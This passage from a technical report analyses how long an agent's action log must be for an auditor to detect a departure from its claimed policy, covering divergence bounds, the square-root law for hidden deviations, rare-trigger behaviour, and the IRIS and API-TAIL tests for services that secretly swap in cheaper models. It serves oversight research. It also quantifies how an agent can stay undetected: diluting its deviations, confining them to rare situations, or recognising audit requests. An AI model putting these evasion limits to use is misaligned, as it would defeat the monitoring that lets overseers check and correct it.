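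In the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, D can be the divergence in either direction, so the inequality is useful even when the divergence in one direction is infinite. With a finite D, its lower bound on total error also stays above zero however long the log is. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation by √(nD/2), gives no information once nD reaches 2 nats, as it does after ten thousand orders from the 51% agent. At that point the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality shows that the total error is at least 7%, while the best test's total error is 32%. Because the inequality treats both errors alike, it is of little use to an auditor who needs one of them to be extremely small.

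Hellinger divergence determines the required log length only when the auditor wants a reasonably reliable verdict. *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model* (2026) gives the formula for a total variation distance between logs of at least 1/3, and notes that other factors matter below that. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) show in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that reaching a small distance γ may take as few as about γ²/h² actions or as many as about γ/h². The two supplier agents lie at opposite ends of this range. Relative to 1/h², weak evidence of deviation comes much sooner from the 51% agent, because every order provides a little, while the other agent's log shows no deviation until the forbidden supplier appears.

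### When one error matters more than the other

If both error rates must be below the same small number δ, the required length of the log is of order ln(1/δ)/h². In this report, α is one in a million and β is 5%, so the rates differ by a factor of 50,000. Pensia and colleagues show that when α is smaller than β, the Hellinger divergence alone only places the required length between the order of ln(1/β)/h² and that of ln(1/α)/h². For the rates in this report, the two ends of that range differ by a factor of 4.6.

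Their example compares a coin that never lands heads with one that lands heads with probability ε. In an audit, the first coin corresponds to an agent that claims to send a random one in 1,000 orders to a backup supplier but never does. The auditor's only evidence is that the backup supplier gets no orders. An honest agent would also go n orders without using it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the auditor can't accuse the agent until this probability falls to α. That takes about ln(1/α)/ε orders, or 13,800.

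Swapping the claimed and actual policies gives the forbidden-supplier case again, in which the agent claims never to use the backup supplier but does so once in 1,000 orders. The log must now be about ln(1/β)/ε orders long, or 3,000, which is of order 1/ε for a fixed miss rate. A stricter standard of proof lengthens only the first agent's log. The Hellinger divergence is symmetric, so it is about ε in both cases and cannot distinguish them. The working rule is exactly right for the first agent but gives no useful figure for the second, because the second agent's KL divergence is infinite.

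Pensia and colleagues derive a formula that holds, up to constant factors, for all such cases with error rates of at most 1/8. It requires h² ≤ 0.25 as h² is defined here, or 0.125 in their paper, which includes an extra factor of ½ in the definition. This condition excludes policies so different that one or two actions might be enough to tell them apart. The 85% agent meets it, with an h² of 0.15, but the agent that always picks A does not, with an h² of 0.59.

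They first turn the two error rates into a bet. An agent deviates with prior probability π, and the auditor wants the overall chance of a wrong verdict to be at most δ. Up to constant factors, an auditor with error rates α and β faces the same problem as one with π = α/(α + β) and δ = πβ. With the rates used here, π is about one in 50,000. The formula then has three regimes, depending on how lax the miss rate is compared with the false accusation rate:

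- If β is above about 1%, the log length is of order π ln(1/π)/I. The numerator measures the auditor's initial uncertainty about the agent, and I is the mutual information between one action and the answer, that is, the average amount by which one action reduces the uncertainty.
- If β is between about √α and 1%, the auditor can split the log into blocks, test each one to a laxer standard and go by the majority of the verdicts. The necessary length is then the length of one block times a factor of order ln(1/β). Pensia and colleagues prove that no other method does much better.
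- If β is below about √α, the length is of order ln(1/α)/h², as it would be if both error rates were equally strict.

An auditor who tolerates a 5% miss rate is in the first regime. When α is one in a million, the third regime begins at a miss rate of about 0.1%.

### Later refinements

Kazemi, Pensia and Jog (2025), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints*, replaced the three regimes with a single formula whose upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about four. Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito (2026), in *Finite-Sample Binary Hypothesis Testing via Rényi Divergences*, restate it directly in terms of the two error rates. When α ≤ β ≤ 1/32, the log length is between half and twice

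ln(1/(2α)) / D_λ(Q||P), with λ = ln(1/(2α)) / [ln(1/(2α)) + ln(1/(2β))].

D_λ is the Rényi divergence of order λ, defined as ln(Σ q^λ p^(1−λ))/(λ − 1). At λ = ½ it depends only on h², and as λ approaches 1 it approaches the KL divergence. Equal error rates give λ = ½, so the balanced problem depends on the Hellinger divergence. As the limit on false accusations becomes stricter, λ rises towards 1, which is why Stein's lemma uses the KL divergence.

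A miss rate of 5% is just outside this formula's range. Bruno and colleagues also prove an upper bound that holds whenever α + β is below 1 and each policy allows every action the other does. For any λ between 0 and 1, some test meets both error rates with

n = [ln((1 − λ)/α) + (λ/(1 − λ)) ln(λ/β)] / D_λ(Q||P)

actions, rounded up. The table applies it to three of the supplier agents, using the best λ for each.

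| Actual policy | Working rule | Orders the best test needs | Orders proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of orders to A | 69,000 | 102,000 | 134,000 |
| 85% of orders to A | 51 | 70 | 91 |
| 0.1% of orders to C, which P uses with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 62 | 3,000 | 3,200 |

The same paper gives a tighter bound for logs that are too short. With 10,000 orders from the 51% agent and a false accusation rate of one in a million, a standard bound based on KL divergence shows that every test misses the agent at least 80% of the time. Bruno and colleagues use Rényi divergences of order above 1 to raise that minimum to 99.5%. The best test misses the agent 99.7% of the time.

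All these results assume both policies are known exactly. Vallinayagam and colleagues study what happens when a small fraction of the observations may come from some other source. A fraction well below h² changes the sample complexity by at most a constant factor. For the 51% agent, that means an error in P of about 0.01 percentage points, or a hundredth of the lean. Above that level, a relatively tiny increase in the fraction can multiply the necessary log length many times over for some pairs of policies. A test designed for a slightly smaller fraction than the true one can fail completely, with its two error rates adding up to nearly 1 however long the log is.

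### Which divergence to use

The figures below are for a false accusation rate of one in a million and a miss rate of 5%, unless the table lists different rates.

| Question | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Which logs are certainly too short? | KL divergence, in both directions | The larger of 12.9/D(Q\|\|P) and 3.0/D(P\|\|Q) |
| How long a log does a slight, steady lean require? | KL divergence, corrected for fluctuation | 20.5/D(Q\|\|P) |
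| How long a log is enough for a total error of about 10%, even if the departure consists of rare actions? | Hellinger divergence | Two to five times 1/h², if h² is small |
| How long a log is certainly enough? | Rényi divergence of order below 1 | The upper bound above, with the best λ |
| How small can the two error rates together be for a given log? | Total variation distance between whole logs | 1 minus the distance, or the Bretagnolle–Huber bound if the distance is too hard to compute |

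## Why slight, diluted and rare departures stay hidden

Small departures from a claimed policy can leave almost no evidence in a log. An agent may follow another policy on a small random share of its actions, depart from the claimed policy only in rare situations, or occasionally take an action that the claimed policy almost never takes. Halving the frequency of the altered actions quadruples the log an auditor needs if those actions look ordinary and occur at random, but roughly doubles it if they occur only in situations the auditor can recognise or if each one is nearly conclusive evidence of a departure.

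### Dilution

Suppose an agent follows P on most actions but follows another policy, R, on a random fraction ε of them, and its log does not show which. Its actual policy is then

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

The agent that sends 51% of its orders to supplier A fits this description, because it behaves exactly like an agent that picks evenly on 98% of orders and always picks A on the other 2%.

To find the divergence, write T for R(a)/P(a) − 1, so that the likelihood ratio of an action is 1 + εT. Under P, the average of T is zero, because the probabilities in each policy sum to one, and the average of T² is the chi-square divergence χ²(R||P). D(Q||P) is the average under P of (1 + εT) ln(1 + εT). When x is small, (1 + x) ln(1 + x) is close to x + x²/2. The first term averages to zero, which leaves

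D(Q||P) ≈ ε² χ²(R||P) / 2.

Polyanskiy and Wu prove that this approximation becomes exact as ε shrinks if the chi-square divergence is finite. If it is infinite but D(R||P) is finite, the divergence shrinks more slowly than ε² but faster than ε.

In the supplier example, one factor of ε comes from the evidence in each order and the other from the surplus of orders to A.

If R always picks A, χ²(R||P) is exactly 1. The table shows how quickly the necessary log length grows as this agent follows R less often. The last column includes the previous section's correction for chance variation.

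| Orders on which the agent follows R (ε) | Share of orders to A | D(Q\|\|P) per order (nats) | Working rule | Orders the best test needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 0.005 | 2,800 | 4,100 |
| 2% | 51% | 0.0002 | 69,000 | 102,000 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 0.00005 | 276,000 | 409,000 |
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 0.0000005 | 27.6 million | 41 million |

R may itself differ only slightly from P. If the agent sends 55% of the orders in the diluted share to A, instead of all of them, χ²(R||P) falls from 1 to 0.01. At ε = 1%, the rule's result then rises from 276,000 orders to 27.6 million.

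A more unusual R is much easier to detect. If R always takes an action that P takes with probability p, the chi-square divergence is 1/p − 1, or 99 for an action that P takes 1% of the time. The approximation is poor unless ε is well below p. When both are 1%, it gives 0.0050 nats per action, but the true figure is 0.0038. With the true figure, the rule gives about 3,600 actions, compared with 276,000 for the agent that always picks A on 1% of its orders.

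### The square-root rule

An agent that alters k of its n actions on average has ε = k/n. The divergence of the whole log is n times the divergence per action, or

k² χ²(R||P) / (2n).

If k grows in proportion to √n, this total stays the same however long the log gets. An agent can therefore alter more and more actions without becoming easier to detect, though the altered actions make up a shrinking share of the log.

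Suppose an agent should pick evenly on each of a million orders, but sends about 200 of them, chosen at random, to A. The total divergence over the log is 200²/2,000,000, or 0.02 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between its log and an honest agent's is at most √(0.02/2), or 0.10, so no test can flag this agent more than 10 percentage points more often than an honest one. The true maximum is about 8 points. If the auditor requires a false accusation rate of one in a million, even the best test flags this agent fewer than three times in a million.

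A log of a million orders that passes every test is therefore no evidence that the agent altered fewer than 200 of them. The log-likelihood ratio between the two explanations is usually within about 0.4 nats of zero, so the log is rarely more than 1.5 times as probable under one as under the other. The table shows how the numbers change with the length of the log, again for an R that always picks A. The last column uses a false accusation rate of one in a million.

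| Orders in the log | Altered orders that give any test an advantage of at most 10 points | Altered orders that the best test detects 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 640 |
| 1 million | 200 | 6,400 |
| 100 million | 2,000 | 64,000 |

In a log 100 times as long, ten times as many altered orders can go unnoticed, but they make up a tenth as large a share of the total. The numbers also depend on what the agent does instead. If each altered action has a 1% probability under P, about 20 in a million are enough to reach the same 0.02 nats. If the action has zero probability under P, seeing it once proves the deviation.

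The mathematics comes from the study of hidden messages. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) consider a sender who wants to pass a message over a noisy radio channel without a listener noticing the transmission. They use the same steps as above. Divergence adds up over the n uses of the channel and is quadratic in the power of a weak signal, and Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on how well the listener can detect the signal. The sender can pass on the order of √n bits undetected. They also prove that a sender who tries to pass more than that is either detected almost surely or cannot get the message through reliably. They compare this with an older result in steganography, the practice of hiding messages in files such as images, where a sender can safely change about √n of a file's n symbols.

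*First and Second Order Asymptotics in Covert Communication* (2017) describes how later work replaced the rough √n scaling with exact limits for several kinds of channel. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) allows the sender's power to vary over time, and a later step in its proof also applies to agents. If an agent alters action t with probability εₜ, the total divergence is about χ²(R||P)/2 times the sum of the εₜ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected number of altered actions for a fixed sum of squares is largest when all the εₜ are equal. Bunching the altered actions therefore makes them easier to detect, at least for an auditor who knows where to look. If the 200 altered orders all fall within a known stretch of 10,000, the divergence is 2 nats, compared with 0.02 when they are spread evenly over all the orders.

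### Departures in rare situations

An agent may follow P exactly except in certain situations. If these make up a fraction c of all situations and the divergence within them is D_s, the average divergence per action is

D(Q||P) = c × D_s.

This follows directly from averaging the divergence over situations. It is proportional to c, not c², because the log shows which actions to examine.

Suppose the supplier agent always picks A for orders above a certain value, which are 1% of the total, and picks evenly for the rest. Its divergence is 0.01 × 0.693, or 0.0069 nats per order, and the rule gives about 2,000 orders. An agent that always picks A on a random 1% of orders picks A equally often overall, but the rule gives 276,000 orders for it. An auditor who kept only the supplier's name, not each order's value, would need 276,000 orders for either agent.

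The advantage of knowing the situation disappears when the log does not contain it. Suppose the agent favours A only on one order in a million. Every log without such an order is exactly as probable under Q as under P, so it carries zero nats of evidence. To have a probability of at least 1 − η of meeting the situation, the log needs about

n = ln(1/η) / c

actions, or 3 million for a 95% chance. That is only enough to see it once. One order to A supplies just 0.693 nats, and an auditor who waits for 20 such orders, all to A, needs about 28 million orders for a 95% chance of having them.

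Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the same waiting time for safety tests of AI models, where the situation is a trigger that makes a model behave badly. On average, a tester meets the first trigger after 1/c inputs. The paper also gives a limit on what any tester can learn by then. Two models that behave identically without the trigger can differ in their outputs only if a trigger appears, and n random inputs contain none with probability (1 − c)ⁿ. For every test, therefore,

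α + β ≥ (1 − c)ⁿ.

If the agent deviates only in a situation that has a one-in-a-million chance (c) of arising at each action, and the log has 100,000 actions, any test's rates of false accusations and missed deviations add up to at least 90%. With false accusations limited to one in a million, no test can detect the deviation more than about 10% of the time, even if the agent's behaviour in that situation would prove the deviation outright.

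Situations that are rare in testing may be common in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested with little snow and then sold to a customer in a snowy region. Suppose snow makes up 0.1% of the car's tests but half of the customer's trips, and the car is safe in all other conditions. One version of the car is also safe in snow, while another always fails there. After 100 tests, any method of estimating the failure rate in use will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the two versions. A longer record of the customer's own trips would quickly show which version it is, and a tester who can choose the conditions does not have to wait for snow.

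### How much evidence one action can supply

An action a provides ln(Q(a)/P(a)) nats of evidence. Since Q(a) cannot exceed 1, an action that P takes with probability p provides at most ln(1/p) nats each time it occurs. A mistake that an honest agent makes 1% of the time therefore provides at most 4.6 nats, however suspicious it looks, so an auditor who needs 13.8 nats must see at least three such mistakes.

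The maximum applies only if the deviating agent was certain to make the mistake. An agent that follows R on only 1% of its actions usually isn't following R, so its likelihood ratio is at most 0.99 + 0.01/p. For the same mistake, with p = 0.01, that limit is 1.99, or 0.69 nats instead of 4.6. The mistake is strong evidence of deviation only if its probability under P is much lower than the fraction of actions on which the agent follows R.

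The upper limit rarely matters for a language model's whole response. Any particular 500-token text is extremely improbable under P, so ln(1/p) is large. But the text is usually just as improbable under Q, and only the ratio between the two probabilities counts as evidence.

Even a very unusual action may not give an auditor enough evidence. Suppose P takes a certain action with probability 10⁻⁹ and the agent takes it with probability 10⁻⁴. Each occurrence adds ln(100,000), or 11.5 nats, of evidence, and every other action subtracts 0.0001 nats. The divergence is 0.00105 nats per action, so the working rule gives about 13,000 actions.

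In a log of that length, an honest agent has a 13 in a million chance of taking the action at least once, so an auditor who flagged a single occurrence would exceed the permitted false accusation rate. That test stays within the permitted rate only for logs of up to 1,000 actions, and a deviating agent has less than a 10% chance of taking the action in a log that short, so the auditor has to wait for two occurrences. A deviating agent's log of 13,000 actions contains two or more only about 37% of the time, and the chance does not reach 95% until about 47,000 actions. Hellinger divergence, which is about 0.0001 here, gives the right order of magnitude for the required log length.

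If the auditor accepted a false accusation rate of one in 10,000, one occurrence of the action would be enough, and the log would need only 30,000 actions. If P's probability for the action were 10⁻¹² instead, a log of 30,000 actions would be enough even at a false accusation rate of one in a million. The necessary log length therefore depends on how exactly the auditor knows P's probability for the action, which is too small to measure from a log of reasonable length.

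### When dilution leaves clear signs

A company that resells access to language models can dilute its service by sending some requests to a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, an audit designed to detect this from the returned text alone. IRIS repeatedly asks the service for a short random string, such as eight digits or sixteen zeros and ones. Models are bad at producing random strings, and their biases differ from model to model. A classifier trained on responses from known models scores each string by how unlike the advertised model's output it is. A string that scores above a fixed threshold counts as a "tell".

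Their main theorem shows when the number of requests grows as 1/ε and when it grows as 1/ε². Let t_P be the probability that a response from the advertised model is a tell, and t_R the same probability for the cheaper model. Suppose the auditor flags the service as soon as one tell appears. After n requests, the miss rate is at most (1 − εt_R)ⁿ, so

n = ln(1/β) / (εt_R)

requests are enough. If t_R is 50% and the service diverts 10% of requests, that is 60 requests for a miss rate of 5%. If it diverts only 5%, the number doubles to 120.

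An honest service also produces tells, with a false accusation rate of at most n × t_P. The auditor must therefore choose a threshold that keeps t_P at or below α/n. The 1/ε law holds if such a threshold exists and the cheaper model still crosses it often, which requires strings that the cheaper model readily produces and the advertised model almost never does.

If the two models' responses overlap too much for that, the auditor has to compare the frequency of tells with its normal level. The number of requests is then about

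(z_α + z_β)² / (ε² χ²(R||P)).

This is the corrected formula from the previous section, with the chi-square approximation in place of D(Q||P). Zhang and colleagues prove that no test avoids the 1/ε² growth when the two models are similar enough. Because IRIS reduces each string to a yes-or-no tell, it usually needs somewhat more requests than the formula gives. If the advertised model produces a tell 5% of the time and the cheaper one 65% of the time, then at the error rates used in this report, IRIS would need about 14,000 requests to detect a diversion of 2% and 56,000 for 1%.

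The two laws can apply to the same pair of policies at different values of ε. Suppose P makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 actions and R always makes it. Reducing ε from 10% to 1% divides the KL divergence by 23. Reducing ε from 0.1% to 0.01% divides the divergence by 80, close to the square law's factor of 100. Once the agent follows R less often than P makes the mistake, most of the mistakes in the log come from P.

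Zhang and colleagues describe the range between the two laws with an exponent κ, which measures how quickly t_R falls as the auditor makes the threshold stricter. The number of requests needed grows as ε^(−1/(1 − κ)), so κ = 0 gives the 1/ε law and κ = ½ gives the 1/ε² law. In libraries of 17 and 45 models, the number for the median pair grew as ε to a power between −1.02 and −1.10, excluding pairs with too little separation to measure. The researchers claim the 1/ε law only for the dilution rates they tested. Models that share a vocabulary can in principle produce each other's strings, so the number of requests should grow faster once ε is small enough.

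### What IRIS detected

Zhang and colleagues report that, for the 17 models accessed through the reseller OpenRouter, IRIS needed a median across model pairs of about 64 requests at 5% dilution, 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. Halving the dilution doubles the number of requests, almost exactly as the 1/ε law predicts.

The numbers are based on AUROC, the probability that a batch of responses from a diluted service gets a higher average score than a batch from an honest one, with ties counted as half. The researchers counted how many requests a batch needed for this probability to reach 95%. That is a much lower standard than a 5% miss rate with rare false accusations, because an auditor normally has one batch from one service and must choose a threshold. If the scores of both kinds of batch were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 95% would mean detecting half of the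 diluted services at a false accusation rate of 1%, and fewer than 1% of them at a rate of one in a million.

The counts also depend partly on response length and format. In a separate comparison of six leading models, the researchers removed these clues, and the median pair required about 64 requests at 10% dilution. Some pairs remained undetectable after 256 requests at 5 to 10% dilution.

In practice, IRIS uses a fixed-length test of 80 requests. It measures the advertised model's normal rate of tells, then checks whether the service's rate is significantly higher. The researchers simulated diluted services by mixing real responses from two models. The table gives the share of audits in which IRIS flagged the service, first when the classifier had seen the cheaper model during training and then when it had not.

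| Dilution | Flagged, cheaper model known | Flagged, cheaper model unknown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 3% |
| 5% | 11% | 14% |
| 10% | 30% | 32% |
| 20% | 67% | 61% |
| 30% | 85% | 78% |
| 50% | 96% | 91% |

Judging by the ranking measure, 64 requests should be enough to detect a departure at 5% dilution, but this test usually misses it with 80. One reason is that the test keeps the normal rate of tells fixed instead of pushing it towards zero, so the number of requests it needs grows as 1/ε². The advantage is that the auditor does not need to know the extreme tail of the advertised model's scores.

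Learning that tail takes a great many reference responses. With a tighter threshold and a false accusation rate set in advance at 1% or 5%, the researchers reproduced growth close to 1/ε for two smaller versions of the reference model. But when they used 1,000 reference responses to sixteen-symbol strings to set the threshold, the actual false accusation rate was 9 to 14%. By their calculation, even 10,000 reference responses without a single tell can support a test of only 166 requests at a false accusation rate of 5%. A 60-request test at a rate of one in a million needs about 180 million such responses.

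The 80-request test's false accusation rate also varied widely between pairs. It averaged 1.7% and was zero for most pairs, but it was 56% for one. A more cautious version reduced the average to 0.65% and the worst case to 39%, but it lowered the detection rate at 30% dilution from 85% to 78%.

### Pairs that IRIS could not separate

The detection rates for known models cover 218 of the 272 possible combinations of advertised and cheaper model. IRIS marked the other 54 as indeterminate before the audit because the cheaper model produced too few extra tells. If those 54 count as failures, IRIS could detect 30% dilution at least 95% of the time in only about half of all combinations.

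Some of the 54 combinations pair closely related models, such as different sizes of Qwen3 or members of the GPT-4 series. In others, the advertised model's strings are so ordinary that another model's strings rarely stand out among them. This can make detection one-sided, with model A hidden among model B's responses but not the other way round. The models can still be told apart when a service replaces the advertised model on every request. In that case, eight requests were enough to rank almost all replaced services above honest ones, with an AUROC of 99%. The evidence in each response was too weak to detect when mixed with honest responses, but it added up when every response came from the replacement model.

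A model can also be diluted with a slightly different version of itself. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its next token. Zhang and colleagues mixed responses from Qwen3 8B at a temperature of 1.0 with responses from the same model at 0.9, and could not reliably detect the mixture within 256 requests at any dilution they tried. They attribute this to the small chi-square divergence between nearby temperatures, which for a single token is about (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)² times a variance they put at between 1 and 5. With 10% dilution, an auditor who recorded one token per response would need between 66,000 and 330,000 responses at the error rates used here. The researchers do not count changing the temperature as cheating, because it saves a reseller no money.

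Detection also depends on how the diverted requests are spread. IRIS assumes that the service decides separately whether to divert each request. In a simulated 80-request audit with 30% dilution, detection fell from 100% to 77% when diversions came in runs of about 16 requests, because the audit covered only about five independent runs. Bunching makes altered actions easier to detect if the auditor knows where they are, but a short audit can miss them entirely.

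A service could also recognise IRIS's unusual requests and send all of them to the advertised model. The audit log would then contain no relevant situations, and sending more requests would not help. The researchers tried disguising the requests, for example by asking for the random digits inside a line of a device log. Simple filters missed some disguises, and the models remained identifiable, but they regard a service that can recognise a request's purpose as an open problem.

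### Stopping early

IRIS normally fixes the number of requests in advance. Zhang and colleagues also tried checking the evidence after every response and stopping as soon as it was strong enough. One method was an e-process, a running measure of evidence that keeps the false accusation rate below its limit no matter when the auditor stops. The other was the sequential probability ratio test, which tracks the log-likelihood ratio until it crosses a threshold. Both were limited to a 5% false accusation rate and 200 requests.

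With 30% dilution, the e-process, which can stop early when the evidence is strong, needed 28 requests on average to detect a different size of the same model and 68 to detect an unrelated one. It detected both more than 99% of the time. When the cheaper model answered every request, the averages fell to 8 and 17. The e-process flagged honest services 0.45% of the time, compared with 2.35% for the sequential probability ratio test. For the mixture of two temperatures, it almost always reached 200 requests without a verdict and detected the change in only 1% of cases, because the responses contained too little evidence of the change.

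### Dilution in ordinary text

Ordinary responses can carry more evidence than random strings, which are short. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses normal requests, such as conversations and coding problems, and measures how surprising each response is under the advertised model. Honest companies serve the same model with different settings, including temperature, which changes how surprising all its responses are. The test therefore fits one temperature to the whole batch and then counts the responses that remain highly surprising.

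With 200 requests and 10% dilution, the test detected the cheaper model at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and request settings, with a median of 99%. At 5% dilution, the median fell to about 55%. The test falsely accused each of the 26 ordinary honest services in the study at most 6.9% of the time.

To avoid flagging honest services, the test required at least six to nine highly surprising responses out of 200, depending on the model and settings. At 10% dilution, the cheaper model writes about 20 of the 200 responses, and at 5% about 10. At 1% it writes about two, which is too few to reach the threshold even if both are highly surprising. Because the auditor doesn't know P exactly, the threshold has to allow for variation among honest services. The more they can vary, the higher the threshold must be, and the more altered responses can go undetected.

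The hardest case to detect was an earlier version of the advertised model. When its developer served it with default settings, Mei and colleagues detected it no more than 7% of the time, even with 25% dilution and 400 requests. They detected the same version 93% of the time when another company served it, with 10% dilution and the same number of requests, so the serving settings mattered as much as the model.

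*KBF* (2026) tests for substituted models with factual questions at the edge of what a model knows. At a false accusation rate of 5%, two rounds of questions could detect a substitute of similar quality 95% of the time only if it answered at least 22 to 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models. For cheaper, weaker substitutes, the minimum was 15 to 34%. With a single round, it was 34 to 75% for substitutes of similar quality and 22 to 50% for weaker ones.

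## Checking a log while it grows

With a fixed-length test, an auditor has to wait for the last order even if the evidence is overwhelming halfway through. For the agent that sends 51% of its orders to supplier A, the auditor has to wait for 102,000 orders. A test designed for continuous checking reaches the same error rates after about 65,000 orders on average. A related test can catch an agent that follows P for years and then changes, though it limits false accusations in a different way.

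### Why repeated checks cause false accusations

Running the fixed-length test after every order, and stopping as soon as it flags the agent, raises the chance of flagging an honest agent. Each check alone has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. Successive checks use nearly the same orders, so the total is less than the sum of these chances, but it still grows with more checks. An auditor who checks after every order from the 1,000th to the 102,000th will flag roughly 50 honest agents in a million instead of one.

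An auditor who never stops checking will eventually flag every honest agent. The test compares the surplus of orders to A with its standard deviation, which grows with the square root of the log's length. Once the log is 100 times as long, the standard deviation is ten times as large and the early orders hardly affect the result, so the agent is in effect taking a new test. If the checking continues, the agent will eventually fail one of these tests. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) compares this repeated checking to p-hacking, the practice of reanalysing data until something looks significant.

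*Who Drifted* (2026) examines how to detect when a language model that grades another model's output shifts its standards. A common method repeatedly applies a standard significance test to a moving window of recent results. On two datasets, it raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing had changed. An older change detector with a calibrated threshold reduced these rates to 8% and 3%, but it detected a slight shift towards leniency in only 8% and 40% of cases.

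### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which lets an auditor check the log after every action, starting with the first. The auditor starts with a log-likelihood ratio L of zero and adds ln(Q/P) for each action. The auditor flags the agent and stops if L reaches an upper threshold, clears the agent and stops if L falls to a lower threshold, and otherwise waits for the next action.

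The error rates determine the thresholds. As in the proof of Stein's lemma, the logs flagged at an upper threshold u are together at least eᵘ times as probable under Q as under P, so 1 − β ≥ eᵘα. By the same argument, a lower threshold of −v gives β ≤ e⁻ᵛ(1 − α). If L stops almost exactly on a threshold, both inequalities are nearly equalities, so the auditor can set

u = ln[(1 − β)/α] = 13.76 nats and −v = ln[β/(1 − α)] = −3.00 nats.

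For the 51% agent, L can overshoot a threshold by at most about 0.02 nats, the evidence in one order.

The average length follows from what L must be at the end. Each action by an agent that follows Q adds D(Q||P) on average. The auditor decides whether to wait for the next action before seeing it, and so cannot pick out the favourable ones. The average of L at the end is therefore D(Q||P) times the average number of actions, N. L ends at 13.76 with probability 95% and at −3.00 with probability 5%, which gives

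D(Q||P) × E_Q[N] = 0.95 × 13.76 − 0.05 × 3.00 = 12.9 nats.

This is the same 12.9 nats as in the data-processing floor, which also limits the average length of sequential tests. For the 51% agent, the test takes about 65,000 orders on average, 37% fewer than the fixed-length test. For an agent that follows P, L falls by an average of D(P||Q) per action and almost always ends at −3.00, so the auditor clears the agent after about 15,000 orders on average, which is the floor with P and Q swapped.

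Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with error rates at least as low as those of Wald's sequential test needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two policies the agent follows. This holds even for large divergences, where a single action can carry L well past a threshold. For the agent that sends 85% of its orders to A, Wald's test needs just under 50 orders on average, compared with 70 for the fixed-length test.

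An audit can take much longer than average. About 9% of audits of the 51% agent are still undecided after 102,000 orders, when the fixed-length test would have finished. The test is also slow if the agent follows neither policy and sends 50.5% of its orders to A, halfway between P and Q, because L has practically no trend. The auditor then needs about 103,000 orders on average and flags the agent 18% of the time. Wald's *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations* gives closer limits on the average length for such cases, where the average evidence per observation is near zero.

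### Betting against the claimed policy

An auditor watching a working agent may have no reason to clear it and stop looking. The auditor can then drop the lower threshold and flag the agent when L reaches ln(1/α), or 13.8 nats. The 51% agent reaches this after about 69,000 orders on average, which matches the working rule. This is about 4,000 more orders than with the lower threshold, but the auditor will eventually flag any agent that follows Q.

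This one-sided test is an e-process, which Zhang and colleagues also tried with IRIS. An e-process is never negative and averages at most 1 under P, no matter when the auditor stops. As an illustration, suppose the auditor starts with one unit of money and bets on each order before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if the agent followed P. A winning stake on A or B doubles. To bet that the agent sends 51% of orders to A, the auditor puts 51% of the money on A and 49% on B. An order to A multiplies the total by 1.02, and an order to B multiplies it by 0.98. Each multiplier is the likelihood ratio for that order, so the auditor's money always equals the likelihood ratio of the whole log. If the agent follows P, the average multiplier is 1, and the auditor cannot expect to make money.

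Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns wealth into a test: the probability that it ever reaches 1/α under P is at most α. To prove this, suppose the auditor stops when wealth first reaches 1/α, or after n actions if it has not done so by then. Fair bets leave the average wealth at 1, and a stopping rule that cannot see the future does not change that. Logs that reach the threshold leave the auditor with at least 1/α, and the rest leave at least zero. Hence

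1 ≥ (1/α) × Pr(wealth reaches 1/α within n actions),

and the probability is at most α. Since n can be any number, the limit holds however long the auditor goes on checking.

*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) points out that the 1/α threshold is stricter than necessary when the log is limited in length. For the 51% agent, the actual false accusation rate after n orders is about α times the probability that the auditor would have flagged a deviating agent by then. That rate is 0.89 in a million after 102,000 orders and practically zero after 10,000.

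How quickly can wealth grow if the agent does deviate? Any fair bet multiplies wealth by some factor m(a) that averages 1 under P. The numbers P(a)m(a) then add up to 1, so they form a policy, which we can call R, and the multiplier is R(a)/P(a). If the agent follows Q, the logarithm of wealth grows on average by

Σ Q(a) ln[R(a)/P(a)] = D(Q||P) − D(Q||R)

per action. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) proves that the growth rate converges to this value over a long log. Because D(Q||R) is never negative, the best rate is D(Q||P), and the auditor reaches it only by betting on Q itself.

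An auditor generally does better betting on too small a deviation than on too large a one. Against the 51% agent, an auditor who bets on a 50.5% share for A gets three quarters of the best growth rate. One who bets on 52% gets almost no growth, and one who bets on 85% sees their log wealth fall by 0.32 nats per order. The next section covers auditors who do not know which Q to bet on.

Gauthier and colleagues apply the one-sided test to agents whose actions affect the situations they meet. They prove that the average time to flag a deviating agent is at most

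(ln(1/α) + C) / D(Q||P),

where C is the largest amount of evidence, positive or negative, that any single action can supply. The added C covers the overshoot on the last action. In a simulated football game on a grid of 20 squares, the attacker was supposed to follow a policy that the researchers had computed in advance, but it mixed in a more timid policy with weight ε. Detection time grew as 1/ε², as the theory of dilution predicts.

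### Agents that change after a good start

The tests so far assume that the agent follows the same policy throughout the log. Suppose instead that the supplier agent picks evenly for 100,000 orders and then starts sending 51% to A. During the honest period, L falls by 0.0002 nats per order, to about −20. It must then rise 33.8 nats to reach the threshold, which takes 169,000 orders on average instead of 69,000. If the honest period lasts a million orders, detection takes more than a million further orders on average. With Wald's two-sided test, the auditor would have cleared the agent long before it changed.

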